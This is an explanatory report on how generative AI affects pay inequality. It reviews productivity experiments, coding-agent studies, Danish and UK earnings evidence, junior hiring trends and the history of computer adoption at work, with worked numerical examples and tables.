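Two experiments from 2023 found the same pattern among graduates. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent, raised quality by 18 per cent and narrowed the gap between better and worse writers.

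The other experiment involved 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and co-authors (2023) reported that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster. Quality rose by 43 per cent among those who scored in the bottom half of an initial test and by 17 per cent among those in the top half. A more recent summary of the study by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gives these increases as 31 and 11 per cent. Lower starting scores explain part of the gap between the two halves, because a one-point rise is 25 per cent for someone who starts at 4 out of 10 but only 17 per cent for someone who starts at 6.

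On a task that the researchers chose to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They tended to trust the AI's analysis, which had missed a crucial point in the interview notes. Today's models can do far more, so this result is better evidence about people's trust in AI than about what AI can't do.

Newer research also shows this levelling. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Those with the lowest ratings gained most. The top fifth got lower customer ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem, so the assistant narrowed the gap partly by making good workers worse. Staff handle several chats at once, and the best workers spent longer away from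 each customer when they used the assistant.

### Burn-Murdoch's explanation

The experiments compare people who do the same work, and the researchers decide who has AI. In the economy as a whole, people in well-paid office jobs use AI far more than other workers. Burn-Murdoch argues in the Financial Times that AI could narrow the gaps among call-centre workers and among consultants while widening the gap between the two professions, if it helps consultants and erodes jobs that are more routine.

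Suppose two consultants produce 80 and 120 units of work a week, and AI raises the weaker one's output by 40 per cent and the stronger one's by 15 per cent. They now produce 112 and 138 units, so the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.23. Their average rises from 100 to 125 units, while two care workers who do not use AI still average 45. The ratio between the two occupations' averages therefore rises from 2.2 to 2.8.

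The weaker consultant used to produce 1.8 times as much as the average care worker and now produces 2.5 times as much. The same improvement narrows the gap within consulting but widens it between consulting and care.

The example is extreme, because every consultant uses AI and no care worker does. The tracker's rates, 60 per cent of high earners and 16 per cent of everyone else, give a milder result. Assume that only these daily users gain, and that lower earners gain 43 per cent each and high earners only 17 per cent, like the weaker and stronger consultants in the experiment. Average output then rises by:

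- high earners: 0.60 × 17 = 10 per cent
- lower earners: 0.16 × 43 = 7 per cent

The gap still widens slightly, but it would narrow if more than about 24 per cent of lower earners used AI daily. These assumptions are generous to lower earners, because AI can help with many more of a weak consultant's tasks than a cleaner's.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They had no wage data, and they note that AI could increase demand for lower-skilled workers within an occupation while shifting demand towards occupations that employ higher-skilled workers.

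Differences in seniority raise the same problem within a profession. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments give juniors and seniors the same task, whereas in a law firm a junior drafts memos and a partner manages clients. AI is better at drafting memos than at managing clients. It may make the junior faster, but it may also mean the partner needs fewer juniors. An experiment that gives AI to people who already have a job cannot measure that drop in demand for juniors.

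One experiment did compare people with different levels of education, giving them all the same business problem. Lichtinger reports that AI closed about 75 per cent of the productivity gap between those with a high school education and those with further education. This is promising, but employers rarely give the two groups the same work, and many jobs that involve such problems require a degree.

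### Does AI now favour experienced workers?

The tracker found heavy AI use among long-serving workers in their thirties. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told the Financial Times that this matches the company's own observations that AI complements skill, making established experts more productive. If AI helps experts more than beginners, Burn-Murdoch's explanation may be too optimistic, because pay gaps could also widen within occupations.

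The age finding is weak evidence for this. Humlum and Vestergaard found in late 2023 that younger and less experienced workers in Denmark had taken up ChatGPT faster. They surveyed only occupations to which ChatGPT was relevant, while the tracker covers all workers. Many of the youngest workers have jobs in shops and restaurants, where AI has little use, so people in their thirties could use AI more overall even if they use it less than younger colleagues in the same job.

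Heavy use also doesn't prove a large gain. In the customer support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with more than a year's experience at first followed 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 37 per cent among those with less than three months. Within five months the two groups followed its suggestions equally often, but the experienced workers gained much less.

Software development is the best place to test Chatterji's claim, because developers have used several generations of AI tools. Early tools suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average productivity gain of 26 per cent. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little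 or nothing.

With coding agents, developers describe what they want and then check the result, which may require more judgement. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study of Cursor, an AI coding program. After its agent became the default way to generate code, organisations with access merged 39 per cent more code into their projects each week. Workers accepted the agent's code at a 6 per cent higher rate for each extra 6.6 years of experience, whereas less experienced workers had been more likely to accept suggestions from the earlier tools. Experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code.

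A 6 per cent difference is small, and accepting more code does not necessarily mean producing more. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 per cent more often than engineers did, which could mean they used it well or were less able to spot its mistakes.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output more directly. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Its main measure was the number of commits (saved batches of changes to a project). The table shows the increase in weekly commits about five to seven months after adoption.

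| AI tool | All developers (%) | Least active quarter (%) | Most active quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36 | 85 | 21 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 109 | 217 | 62 |
| Agents that work alone (their own commits) | 34 | 105 | 7 |

The least active developers gained most in percentage terms from every kind of tool. With agents working alongside them, their average rose from 0.4 commits a week to about 1.3, while the most active developers went from 20.7 to about 33.5. The ratio between the groups halved, from about 52 to 26, but the difference grew from 20 commits a week to 32. Activity is also a poor measure of skill, because someone who rarely posts code on GitHub may be a beginner or a senior engineer who does most of their work elsewhere.

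Using all three kinds of tool increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180 per cent, but releases of new software by only about 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it. If experienced developers do most of that work, their time could become more valuable as code becomes quicker to produce, even if AI speeds up beginners more.

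There is less experimental evidence on experienced developers using agents. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, but agents have improved greatly since. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, has had trouble with selection in its newer measurements. It suggested shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay for participating developers.

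### How much expertise is enough?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what users need to know to get good results from an agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used its Claude model to rate how well each user knew the task and whether the session succeeded. It counted success as verified only if there was firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests.

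Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate knowledge or more. Novices who ran into trouble gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users. Most of the difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject, and experts did only slightly better than the second group.

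The relevant knowledge was about the task rather than programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script for checking accounts must follow. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of the software group's.

This does not show that AI helps experts most, because experts would also do better without it. If experts would have succeeded in 20 per cent of these tasks on their own and novices in almost none, AI would have added about 10 percentage points for experts and 15 for novices. The ratings are also a weakness, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversations, and a smooth session may make the user look more knowledgeable.

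Experience with AI may matter too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 per cent higher success rate in their conversations. Anthropic's researchers told Axios that this could be because more sophisticated users signed up first. If practice improves results, high earners who started early will be ahead of lower earners who start now, at least for a while.

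The evidence from coding therefore only partly supports Chatterji's claim. Agents seem to be more useful to people who understand the task, and complete beginners struggle with them. But experts benefit little more than competent people, and the least active developers still make the largest percentage gains. AI could narrow the gap between an average accountant and a very good one while doing little for someone who knows no accounting.

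### The gains users report

Anthropic's survey *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, released in April 2026, the day before the FT published its results, found that users in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains. Claude rated users' written answers on a scale where 2 meant no change and 7 the largest gain, and the average was 5.1. Reported gains in high-paid occupations were still high when Anthropic left out computing and mathematics.

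Some low-paid users said AI sped up their own jobs. A customer service worker, for example, used it to adapt old replies to new questions. Others used it for side projects, such as a delivery driver who was setting up an online shop and a landscaper who was building a music app. These projects might eventually bring in money, but they don't make the workers more productive in their current jobs, so they give employers no reason to raise pay.

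The low-paid users in this survey are also unusual. All respondents had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part, and Claude is particularly popular with better-off people. A landscaper who builds apps with it is evidence that a low-paid worker can do so, but not that many do. Also, 42 per cent of respondents did not clearly indicate how AI affected their productivity, and Anthropic had to infer occupations from what respondents wrote.

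Seniority also mattered. Only about a quarter of respondents indicated who benefited from their gains. According to Anthropic, 80 per cent of senior professionals said they personally benefited, compared with 60 per cent of people early in their careers. Some respondents said employers or clients asked for more work when they worked faster. Senior staff may be better able to refuse the extra work or charge for it.

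The Census Bureau's June 2025 survey, which did not recruit through an AI company, found no such boost among the poorest. Bailey reports that 53 per cent of AI users with household incomes above $150,000 said AI made them more productive, compared with 30 per cent of those below $25,000. Multiplying these figures by each group's rate of AI use, also from Bailey, suggests that AI made about 41 per cent of everyone in the richest group feel more productive, compared with 13 per cent in the poorest. The richest group was thus about 3.2 times as likely to feel more productive because of AI, and 1.8 times as likely to use it. The poorest group includes many retired people and students, so the productivity ratio among workers is probably smaller.

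### What would widen or narrow pay gaps?

AI can raise a worker's output without raising their pay. If consultants each produce 25 per cent more and their number stays the same, their firms may have to cut prices to sell the extra work. How far prices fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *e* is constant, then

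revenue per consultant = *k* × (output per consultant)^(1 − 1/*e*)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose that pay follows revenue and that care workers' pay does not change. In the earlier example, consultants started with 2.2 times as much as care workers. The ratio would then change as follows:

- If clients want much more consulting at lower prices (*e* = 2), revenue per consultant rises by 12 per cent and the ratio increases to 2.5.
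- If clients spend the same total as before (*e* = 1), the ratio stays at 2.2.
- If clients want little more than they already buy (*e* = 0.5), revenue falls by 20 per cent and the ratio drops to 1.8.

Pay gaps between occupations are therefore most likely to widen where AI makes well-paid people more productive and there is plenty of unmet demand for their work.

Pay gaps could narrow if AI lets more people into well-paid occupations. The economist David Autor argued in Fortune (2024) that AI could help workers "equipped with necessary foundational skills" take on decisions that now belong to doctors, lawyers and other experts. In a model by Lichtinger and a co-author, easier entry tends to reduce pay gaps, while higher productivity tends to increase them. AI would do less to ease entry where the law requires a licence, because a nurse with an excellent AI tool is still not allowed to work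 as a surgeon.

Some evidence suggests that freelance work has become easier to enter. UX Tigers describes a study of more than two million contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, which found that credentials and reputation now count for less when clients choose whom to hire. Freelancing is easier for newcomers to enter than most work, since clients can judge a short piece of work without caring much who did it.

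Pay gaps also depend on which employers adopt AI. London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* concludes that better technology can raise wages for many workers when it spreads to less advanced companies, but workers fall behind if only the leading companies use it. A receptionist at a small clinic would gain more from a modest tool that the clinic buys than from a much better one at a big hospital.

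Finally, AI could narrow pay gaps by replacing some of the people who now use it most. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Financial Times that well-paid users might be "winners" now but "losers" in the long run. Her research considers a future in which AI does most work that can be done remotely, and workers move to jobs that need them in person. The pay gap between consultants and care workers might then grow more slowly or even shrink, but former consultants seeking care jobs could also hold down wages there. Part of the income that consultants used to earn would go to the owners of the technology. Daron Acemoglu told the Financial Times that AI is almost certain to increase inequality between labour and capital.

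## Has using AI changed pay or jobs so far?

Using AI has had almost no measurable effect on pay so far. At least in the United States, employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI. The FT-Focaldata tracker can't settle either question, because its first wave recorded AI use and pay at a single point in time.

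Daily AI users can earn more than other workers even if AI has never raised anyone's pay, if better-paid people are more likely to take it up. This is called selection. Suppose a fifth of workers earn £60,000 and the rest £30,000, and that 60 per cent of the better-paid group and 16 per cent of the others use AI daily. Daily users would then earn £44,500 on average and everyone else £33,200, a difference of 34 per cent that comes entirely from selection. To find out whether AI also raises pay, researchers have to follow the same people from before they started using it.

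### Computers and pencils

Economists had the same argument about computers in the 1990s. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1993) used a US household survey from 1984 to 1989 to compare people who used a computer at work with otherwise similar people who did not. Computer users earned 10 to 15 per cent more. Krueger tried several statistical models to allow for differences between the two groups that the survey had not measured. He calculated that the growth in computer use could account for a third to a half of the rise in the financial return to education during the 1980s.

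In 1997 the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested this idea with three large surveys of German workers that also covered simpler tools. Computer users in Germany earned a premium similar to the American one. But people who used a pen or pencil at work also earned roughly 10 to 13 per cent more than similar people who didn't, and people who sat down at work earned a premium almost as large. Pencils and chairs can't raise pay by that much themselves, but they go with office work, which paid better for reasons that the usual statistical controls missed. The same could be true of computers.

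This weakened Krueger's evidence but did not prove that computers had no effect. A later study, *Computers and the Wage Structure*, also concluded that estimates like his overstated the return to computer use. It found that most of the growth in US inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, which does not fit with computers being the main cause. But *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) found strong and persistent growth in the demand for graduates, mainly because individual industries had shifted towards more educated staff. Industries that used computers more shifted faster.

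If computers raised demand for graduates in general, they also raised the pay of graduates who didn't use them, and a comparison of users with non-users would not show this. AI could likewise change pay across a whole occupation while leaving little difference in pay between workers who use it and those who don't.

### AI users' pay in Denmark

The best direct evidence on pay comes from Humlum and Vestergaard. They linked their late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours, from years before ChatGPT's release up to December 2024. This let them compare the change in users' pay with the change in non-users' pay. The method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed advantage users had at the start.

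Chatbot users earn more than non-users, a premium like Krueger's, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots have not widened it. After allowing for occupation, age, sex and experience, workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than non-users without such encouragement. Those who used them without encouragement earned about 4 per cent more. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 per cent, and the results for hours are similar.

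An effect at that limit would barely change the pay gap between high and lower earners. If AI had raised every daily user's pay by 2 per cent, average pay would have risen by 1.2 per cent among high earners (0.60 × 2) and 0.3 per cent among everyone else (0.16 × 2). A high earner who used to earn twice as much as a lower earner would now earn, on average, about 2.02 times as much.

The first version of the study, from May 2025, used records up to June 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 1 per cent. In that version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots saved users 2.8 per cent of their working time, and that 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached their pay. That would add between £25 and £60 a year to a salary of £30,000.

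Light use does not seem to explain the result. Daily users had no detectable gain in earnings, and neither did people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. The estimates were also close to zero in each of the 11 occupations, although they are much less precise for single occupations. Pay rules are not an obvious explanation either. Teachers' pay depends on collective agreements, while software developers and marketers negotiate individually, but their results did not differ systematically.

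Sarah O'Connor has warned in the Financial Times about self-reported productivity gains. Some workers may overestimate the time they save. Others may save time but spend it on work that employers do not pay extra for. In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other tasks, some of which existed only because of AI. Teachers, for example, reported having to detect homework written with a chatbot. Workers may also accept the same pay for a job that has become easier or more interesting.

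When Humlum and Vestergaard asked respondents whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7 per cent of users and 99.5 per cent of non-users said no.

Chatbot users did change occupation more often. By December 2024 they were working more hours in a new occupation than non-users, a difference of about 4 per cent of a full-time job. The link was strongest in IT support and, to some extent, office work. It was absent in occupations that require years of prior education, such as teaching and accountancy. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This could be an early sign of AI helping people into better-paid work, or it could reflect the fact that people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job. A fairer test would compare these users with people who switched without using AI. Switching may also lead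 people to use chatbots, because the new work is unfamiliar.

The study's records end in 2024, before most employers had any experience with agents, so it provides little evidence about the tools that developers and analysts now use. It would also miss any effect shared by users and non-users, but the researchers looked for such effects and found none. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 per cent of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

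### Pay in the UK

British evidence looks more favourable to AI, but it is harder to tell whether AI raised pay or whether people who would have earned more anyway were more likely to use it. Schulz, Valizade and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI help close the UK pay gap?*, combined two nationally representative datasets, one on employers' technology and one on employees' pay. They found that people who regularly used AI tools tended to earn more, after allowing for education, occupation, gender, age and union presence. Frequent use was associated with higher pay particularly among less qualified workers. The gains were more evenly spread where employers consulted or negotiated with staff over pay.

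The researchers matched the datasets by industry, region and workplace size, not by employer. A clerk at a small Leeds law firm would be linked to AI adoption at similar firms in the area, whether or not their own firm had adopted it.

The study's main weakness is that workers who use AI might have earned more anyway. Schulz and colleagues report an association between AI use and pay, not a rise in people's pay after they started using AI. This problem may be especially serious among less qualified workers. Someone without A levels who uses AI all day is more likely to be an office manager than a cleaner, and an office manager would probably earn more than a cleaner even without AI. Broad controls for occupation can't remove all of that difference. The finding is a good reason to follow less qualified workers over time, but it is not yet evidence that AI would raise their pay.

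### What executives report

Employers have not noticed much effect either. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms from November 2025 to January 2026, a year after the Danish records end. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. Serôdio reports in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* that AI reduced employment at British firms by an average of 0.14 per cent, or about one job at a firm with 700 staff.

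Executives know their firms' sales and staff numbers, but few could pick out a small effect from AI. If sales per employee normally vary by several per cent from year to year, a 1 per cent gain from AI could not be detected without a comparison group. The survey can therefore rule out large effects more reliably than small ones. Respondents expected larger effects over the following three years, with an average productivity rise of 1.4 per cent across the four countries and 2.25 per cent in the US.

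### Is AI reducing junior jobs?

Focaldata warned that junior roles in consultancy, finance and law may be at acute risk. The Financial Times reported a concern that senior staff may now give AI the work they once gave to juniors, which would leave new recruits with fewer chances to learn. Comparisons of workers' pay can't detect this kind of harm, because they leave out people firms never hired.

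The most detailed evidence comes from the US. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, which is roughly the share of the work that AI could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. There was no comparable gap for older workers.

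The 19 per cent gap opened because firms hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, not because more of them left. It does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across all occupations fell by only 2 per cent. Base salaries hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs.

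Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several other explanations, but they describe these results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Differences allowed for | Gap in growth (points) | Margin of error (points) |
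|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 8 |
| Remote work | 15 | 9 |
| Share of graduates | 9 | 10 |
| All three | 8 | 11 |

Adjusting for education changes the gap most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it, and the margin of error then includes zero. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their education, or because demand for them fell for some reason other than AI, the smaller figure is the fairer estimate of AI's role. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so graduates' problems can't be the whole explanation.

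The pandemic also makes the decline in the most exposed occupations harder to interpret. Early in the pandemic, they gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, and some of their later decline only reversed this. But by November 2022 they were back at about their 2018–2019 position, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it, which a return to normal would not explain.

The ADP firms are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be large and a larger share of their workers are in exposed occupations than in the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. In the government's American Community Survey it was only 2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The national effect may therefore be much smaller than 19 per cent.

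### Evidence from other countries

Early-career employment has fallen similarly in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Early-career workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the estimates, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use could account for only 0.14 points of that fall, less than a quarter.

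An American study found the opposite. According to Serôdio, Harvard researchers used the employment histories of 65 million US workers and found that junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by 9 per cent within six quarters, while senior employment was unaffected. The American researchers identified adopters from job advertisements that asked for AI skills, whereas the Danish researchers asked workers about their employer's policy. A firm that advertises for AI specialists has probably gone further than one that tells its staff to try a chatbot, so it might cut junior jobs sooner. It might also be reorganising for other reasons. Neither comparison would pick up firms that stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them later.

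SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. But Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, notes that research in Australia and Denmark found little evidence that AI was the cause.

British data partly support Focaldata's warning. Bouke Klein Teeselink, whose research Serôdio cites, found that firms were cutting entry-level posts most aggressively in software, finance and professional services. But employment among 16- to 24-year-olds fell most steeply in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which are among the sectors least exposed to AI. Higher minimum wages for young people and other rising hiring costs better explain those falls. AI may be making it harder to become a junior consultant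 in the UK, but it is probably not the main reason so many young people are out of work.

### Remote work or the wider economy?

Remote work is one rival explanation to AI for the fall in junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of the London School of Economics studied hiring in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, where the junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They argue that juniors working remotely learn more slowly and take up more of their seniors' time, so firms that have moved to remote work have less reason to hire them.

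The effect of remote work is hard to separate from that of AI because the same jobs tend to suit both. Developers, accountants and consultants can work from home and use AI, while roofers can do little of either. According to Serôdio, when Lambert and Schindler looked at remote work or AI on its own, the junior share fell by 1.4 to 1.9 points more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to it. When they included both, the figure for remote work stayed about the same and the figure for AI was close to zero.

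Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied almost the same method as Lambert and Schindler to the ADP payroll records and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles instead of payrolls. Brynjolfsson's team also found slower growth in youth employment in exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work cannot directly explain those cases, but it may still account for part of the decline in consultancy, finance and law, where it is much more common.

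Google and OpenAI told the Financial Times that the wider economy, not AI, was the main cause of the slowdown in early-career jobs. The argument is reasonable, although both companies sell AI and would prefer not to be blamed. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. When firms of all kinds hire less and dismiss few people, people looking for a first job suffer most.

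A weak economy helps explain why young people in general are struggling, but it is a poorer explanation of why those in exposed occupations are doing worse. The ADP gap kept widening after interest rates stabilised and then fell, and adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates did not change it. That adjustment is imperfect, because the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Even so, AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, though nobody has yet reliably measured by how much. The case is weaker for British consultancy, finance and law, so Focaldata's "may" is appropriate.

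### Labour and capital

Daron Acemoglu predicts that AI will increase inequality between labour income, which people earn by working, and capital income, which they receive from owning assets such as shares, property and machines. The tracker does not measure this, so its survey of workers' pay could show wages becoming more equal while society as a whole became less equal.

For example, suppose two workers earn 20 and 40 and a business owner receives 40. AI then raises total income from 100 to 120, with 24 and 40 going to the workers and 56 to the owner. The better-paid worker now earns 1.7 times as much as the other, down from twice as much. But labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 53 per cent, and the owner, who used to receive the same as the better-paid worker, now receives 40 per cent more.

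Leigh expects novices to catch up with experienced colleagues while most of the gains go to the owners of capital. He warns that the few companies that own the most advanced AI models could act like toll roads, charging businesses throughout the economy for access. Competition between AI companies would limit these charges. According to GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, AI could mainly raise the productivity of high earners in the near term, and later move income from labour to capital as it automates more work.

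Capital's share of US income is still rising, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). This is consistent with Acemoglu's prediction, but the rise continues a long-running trend, so not all of it should be attributed to AI. The lab tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the US economy. As of May 2026, it classed only two as strong evidence, one of them the capital share, and seven, including productivity growth, as showing no evidence. If AI were already replacing labour on a large scale, productivity should be growing faster than before. Acemoglu may well be right about the future, but the rise in capital's share does not yet prove it.

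### Are heavy users the easiest to replace?

Ioana Marinescu told the Financial Times that heavier use of AI "might imply greater vulnerability to eventual replacement", so today's pay figures could also mislead. A worker who can give AI half of their tasks today may be showing their employer which half of the job to automate. If so, the high earners in the tracker would be more at risk than the lower earners who hardly use AI.

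Many heavy users share this worry. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). On average, people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for those who did not. Among similar people in the same broad occupational group, those who used AI for ten more hours a week gave estimates 3 percentage points higher.

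Users with above-average fears were also more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while less worried users more often used it for writing. In the tracker, people who write code were among the most positive about AI and professional writers among the most negative. Both findings can be true, because someone who uses AI for writing may be a manager drafting emails rather than a professional writer, and a developer can enjoy using a tool while fearing its future effects.

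These fears have not come true so far. Hartley and colleagues, who believe the fears may come from seeing what AI can do, found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations. The ADP data suggest that how people use AI matters more than how much they use it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but total use made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for this. Among workers over 50, heavier use was associated with slower employment growth in one version of the analysis, but not clearly in a version based on newer usage data.

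John Burn-Murdoch has argued almost the reverse of Marinescu's case. In the Financial Times' *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*, he recalls that spreadsheets destroyed many bookkeeping jobs in the 1980s while the number of accountants and financial analysts rose sharply. Accountants used spreadsheets to do work they had previously given to lower-paid colleagues. If AI works the same way, the common belief that it mainly threatens the highest-paid "may be back to front". He adds that demand and regulation matter as much as what AI can do. Radiologists, for instance, have kept their jobs partly because rules and insurance effectively prohibit fully automated radiology.

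The two arguments may apply at different times, since Burn-Murdoch limits his to the medium term and Marinescu describes the long run. A solicitor who uses AI to draft contracts may need fewer paralegals for the next few years, but still lose the work later if clients decide they can trust the AI without the solicitor.

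## Will lower earners catch up?

AI is less likely to widen pay gaps if lower earners soon use it as much as high earners do. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at the Oxford Internet Institute, expects the difference in use to fade. He told the Financial Times that personal computers followed the same pattern, and that the disparity evened out as they became widespread. "The inequality will sort itself out over time," he said, though he would be more worried if that took "a decade or two".

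### Did the gap in computer use close?

The US Census Bureau asked workers several times whether they used a computer at work, as part of the household survey that Krueger used to study computer users' pay. A quarter did in October 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and 56 per cent did in October 2003, according to the US National Center for Education Statistics' *Digest of Education Statistics* (2004). The table compares graduates with people whose education ended at high school.

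| Year | Graduates using a computer at work (%) | High school only (%) | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 3.1 |
| 1993 | 69 | 34 | 35 | 4.2 |
| 1997 | 74 | 36 | 38 | 4.9 |
| 2003 | 82 | 40 | 42 | 6.7 |

The gap nearly doubled in percentage points over these 19 years, and graduates were still about twice as likely as high school leavers to use a computer at work. The 1984 row covers workers aged 18 to 64 and includes people with higher degrees among the graduates, while the later rows cover all adult workers and include as graduates only those whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. These differences matter little, because on the 1984 definitions the 1993 figures would be 70 and 35 per cent.

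The gap also showed little sign of closing soon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) describes computer use in October 2003 as only slightly higher than in September 2001. Both groups in the table had gained less than two percentage points over that period.

The pattern is much the same for family income. Between 1993 and 2003, computer use at work rose from 66 to 75 per cent in families with at least $75,000 and from 25 to 30 per cent in those with less than $20,000. The income bands are not adjusted for inflation, so they cover slightly different kinds of family in each year.

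Frey's account fits some occupations much better than others. NCES's *Digest of Education Statistics* (2003) reports that the share of schoolteachers using a computer at work rose from 49 per cent in 1993 to 72 per cent in 2001. The share of executives and managers rose from 72 to 80 per cent, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 23 points to 8. Clerical workers were already ahead of executives in 1993, at 77 per cent. But the share rose only from 15 to 20 per cent among machine operators and labourers, and from 15 to 24 per cent among service workers. Computers became common in jobs where people worked with documents and records, including modestly paid ones, and remained uncommon in most others.

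These figures end before smartphones, so the gap may have narrowed later. But it had already lasted two decades, the length of time Frey said would be worrying.

It is less clear how much the gap in computer use added to wage inequality. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* notes that rising labour market inequality followed the PC revolution. But Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, point out that US wage inequality stabilised in the 1990s although computer technology kept advancing. The gap in computer use between graduates and high school leavers was still growing in those years. A lasting gap in AI use therefore need not steadily widen pay differences.

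### AI use since the survey

AI is spreading faster than computers did. In Gallup's surveys of US employees, 4 per cent used AI daily at work in both mid-2023 and mid-2024, and 8 per cent did by mid-2025. The table continues the series with figures for February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026), the second quarter of 2026 (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026) and August 2026 (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

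| Survey | Daily (%) | A few times a week or more (%) | A few times a year or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 8 | 19 | 40 |
| August 2025 | 10 | 23 | 45 |
| February 2026 | 13 | 28 | 50 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 15 | 30 | 52 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 32 | 53 |

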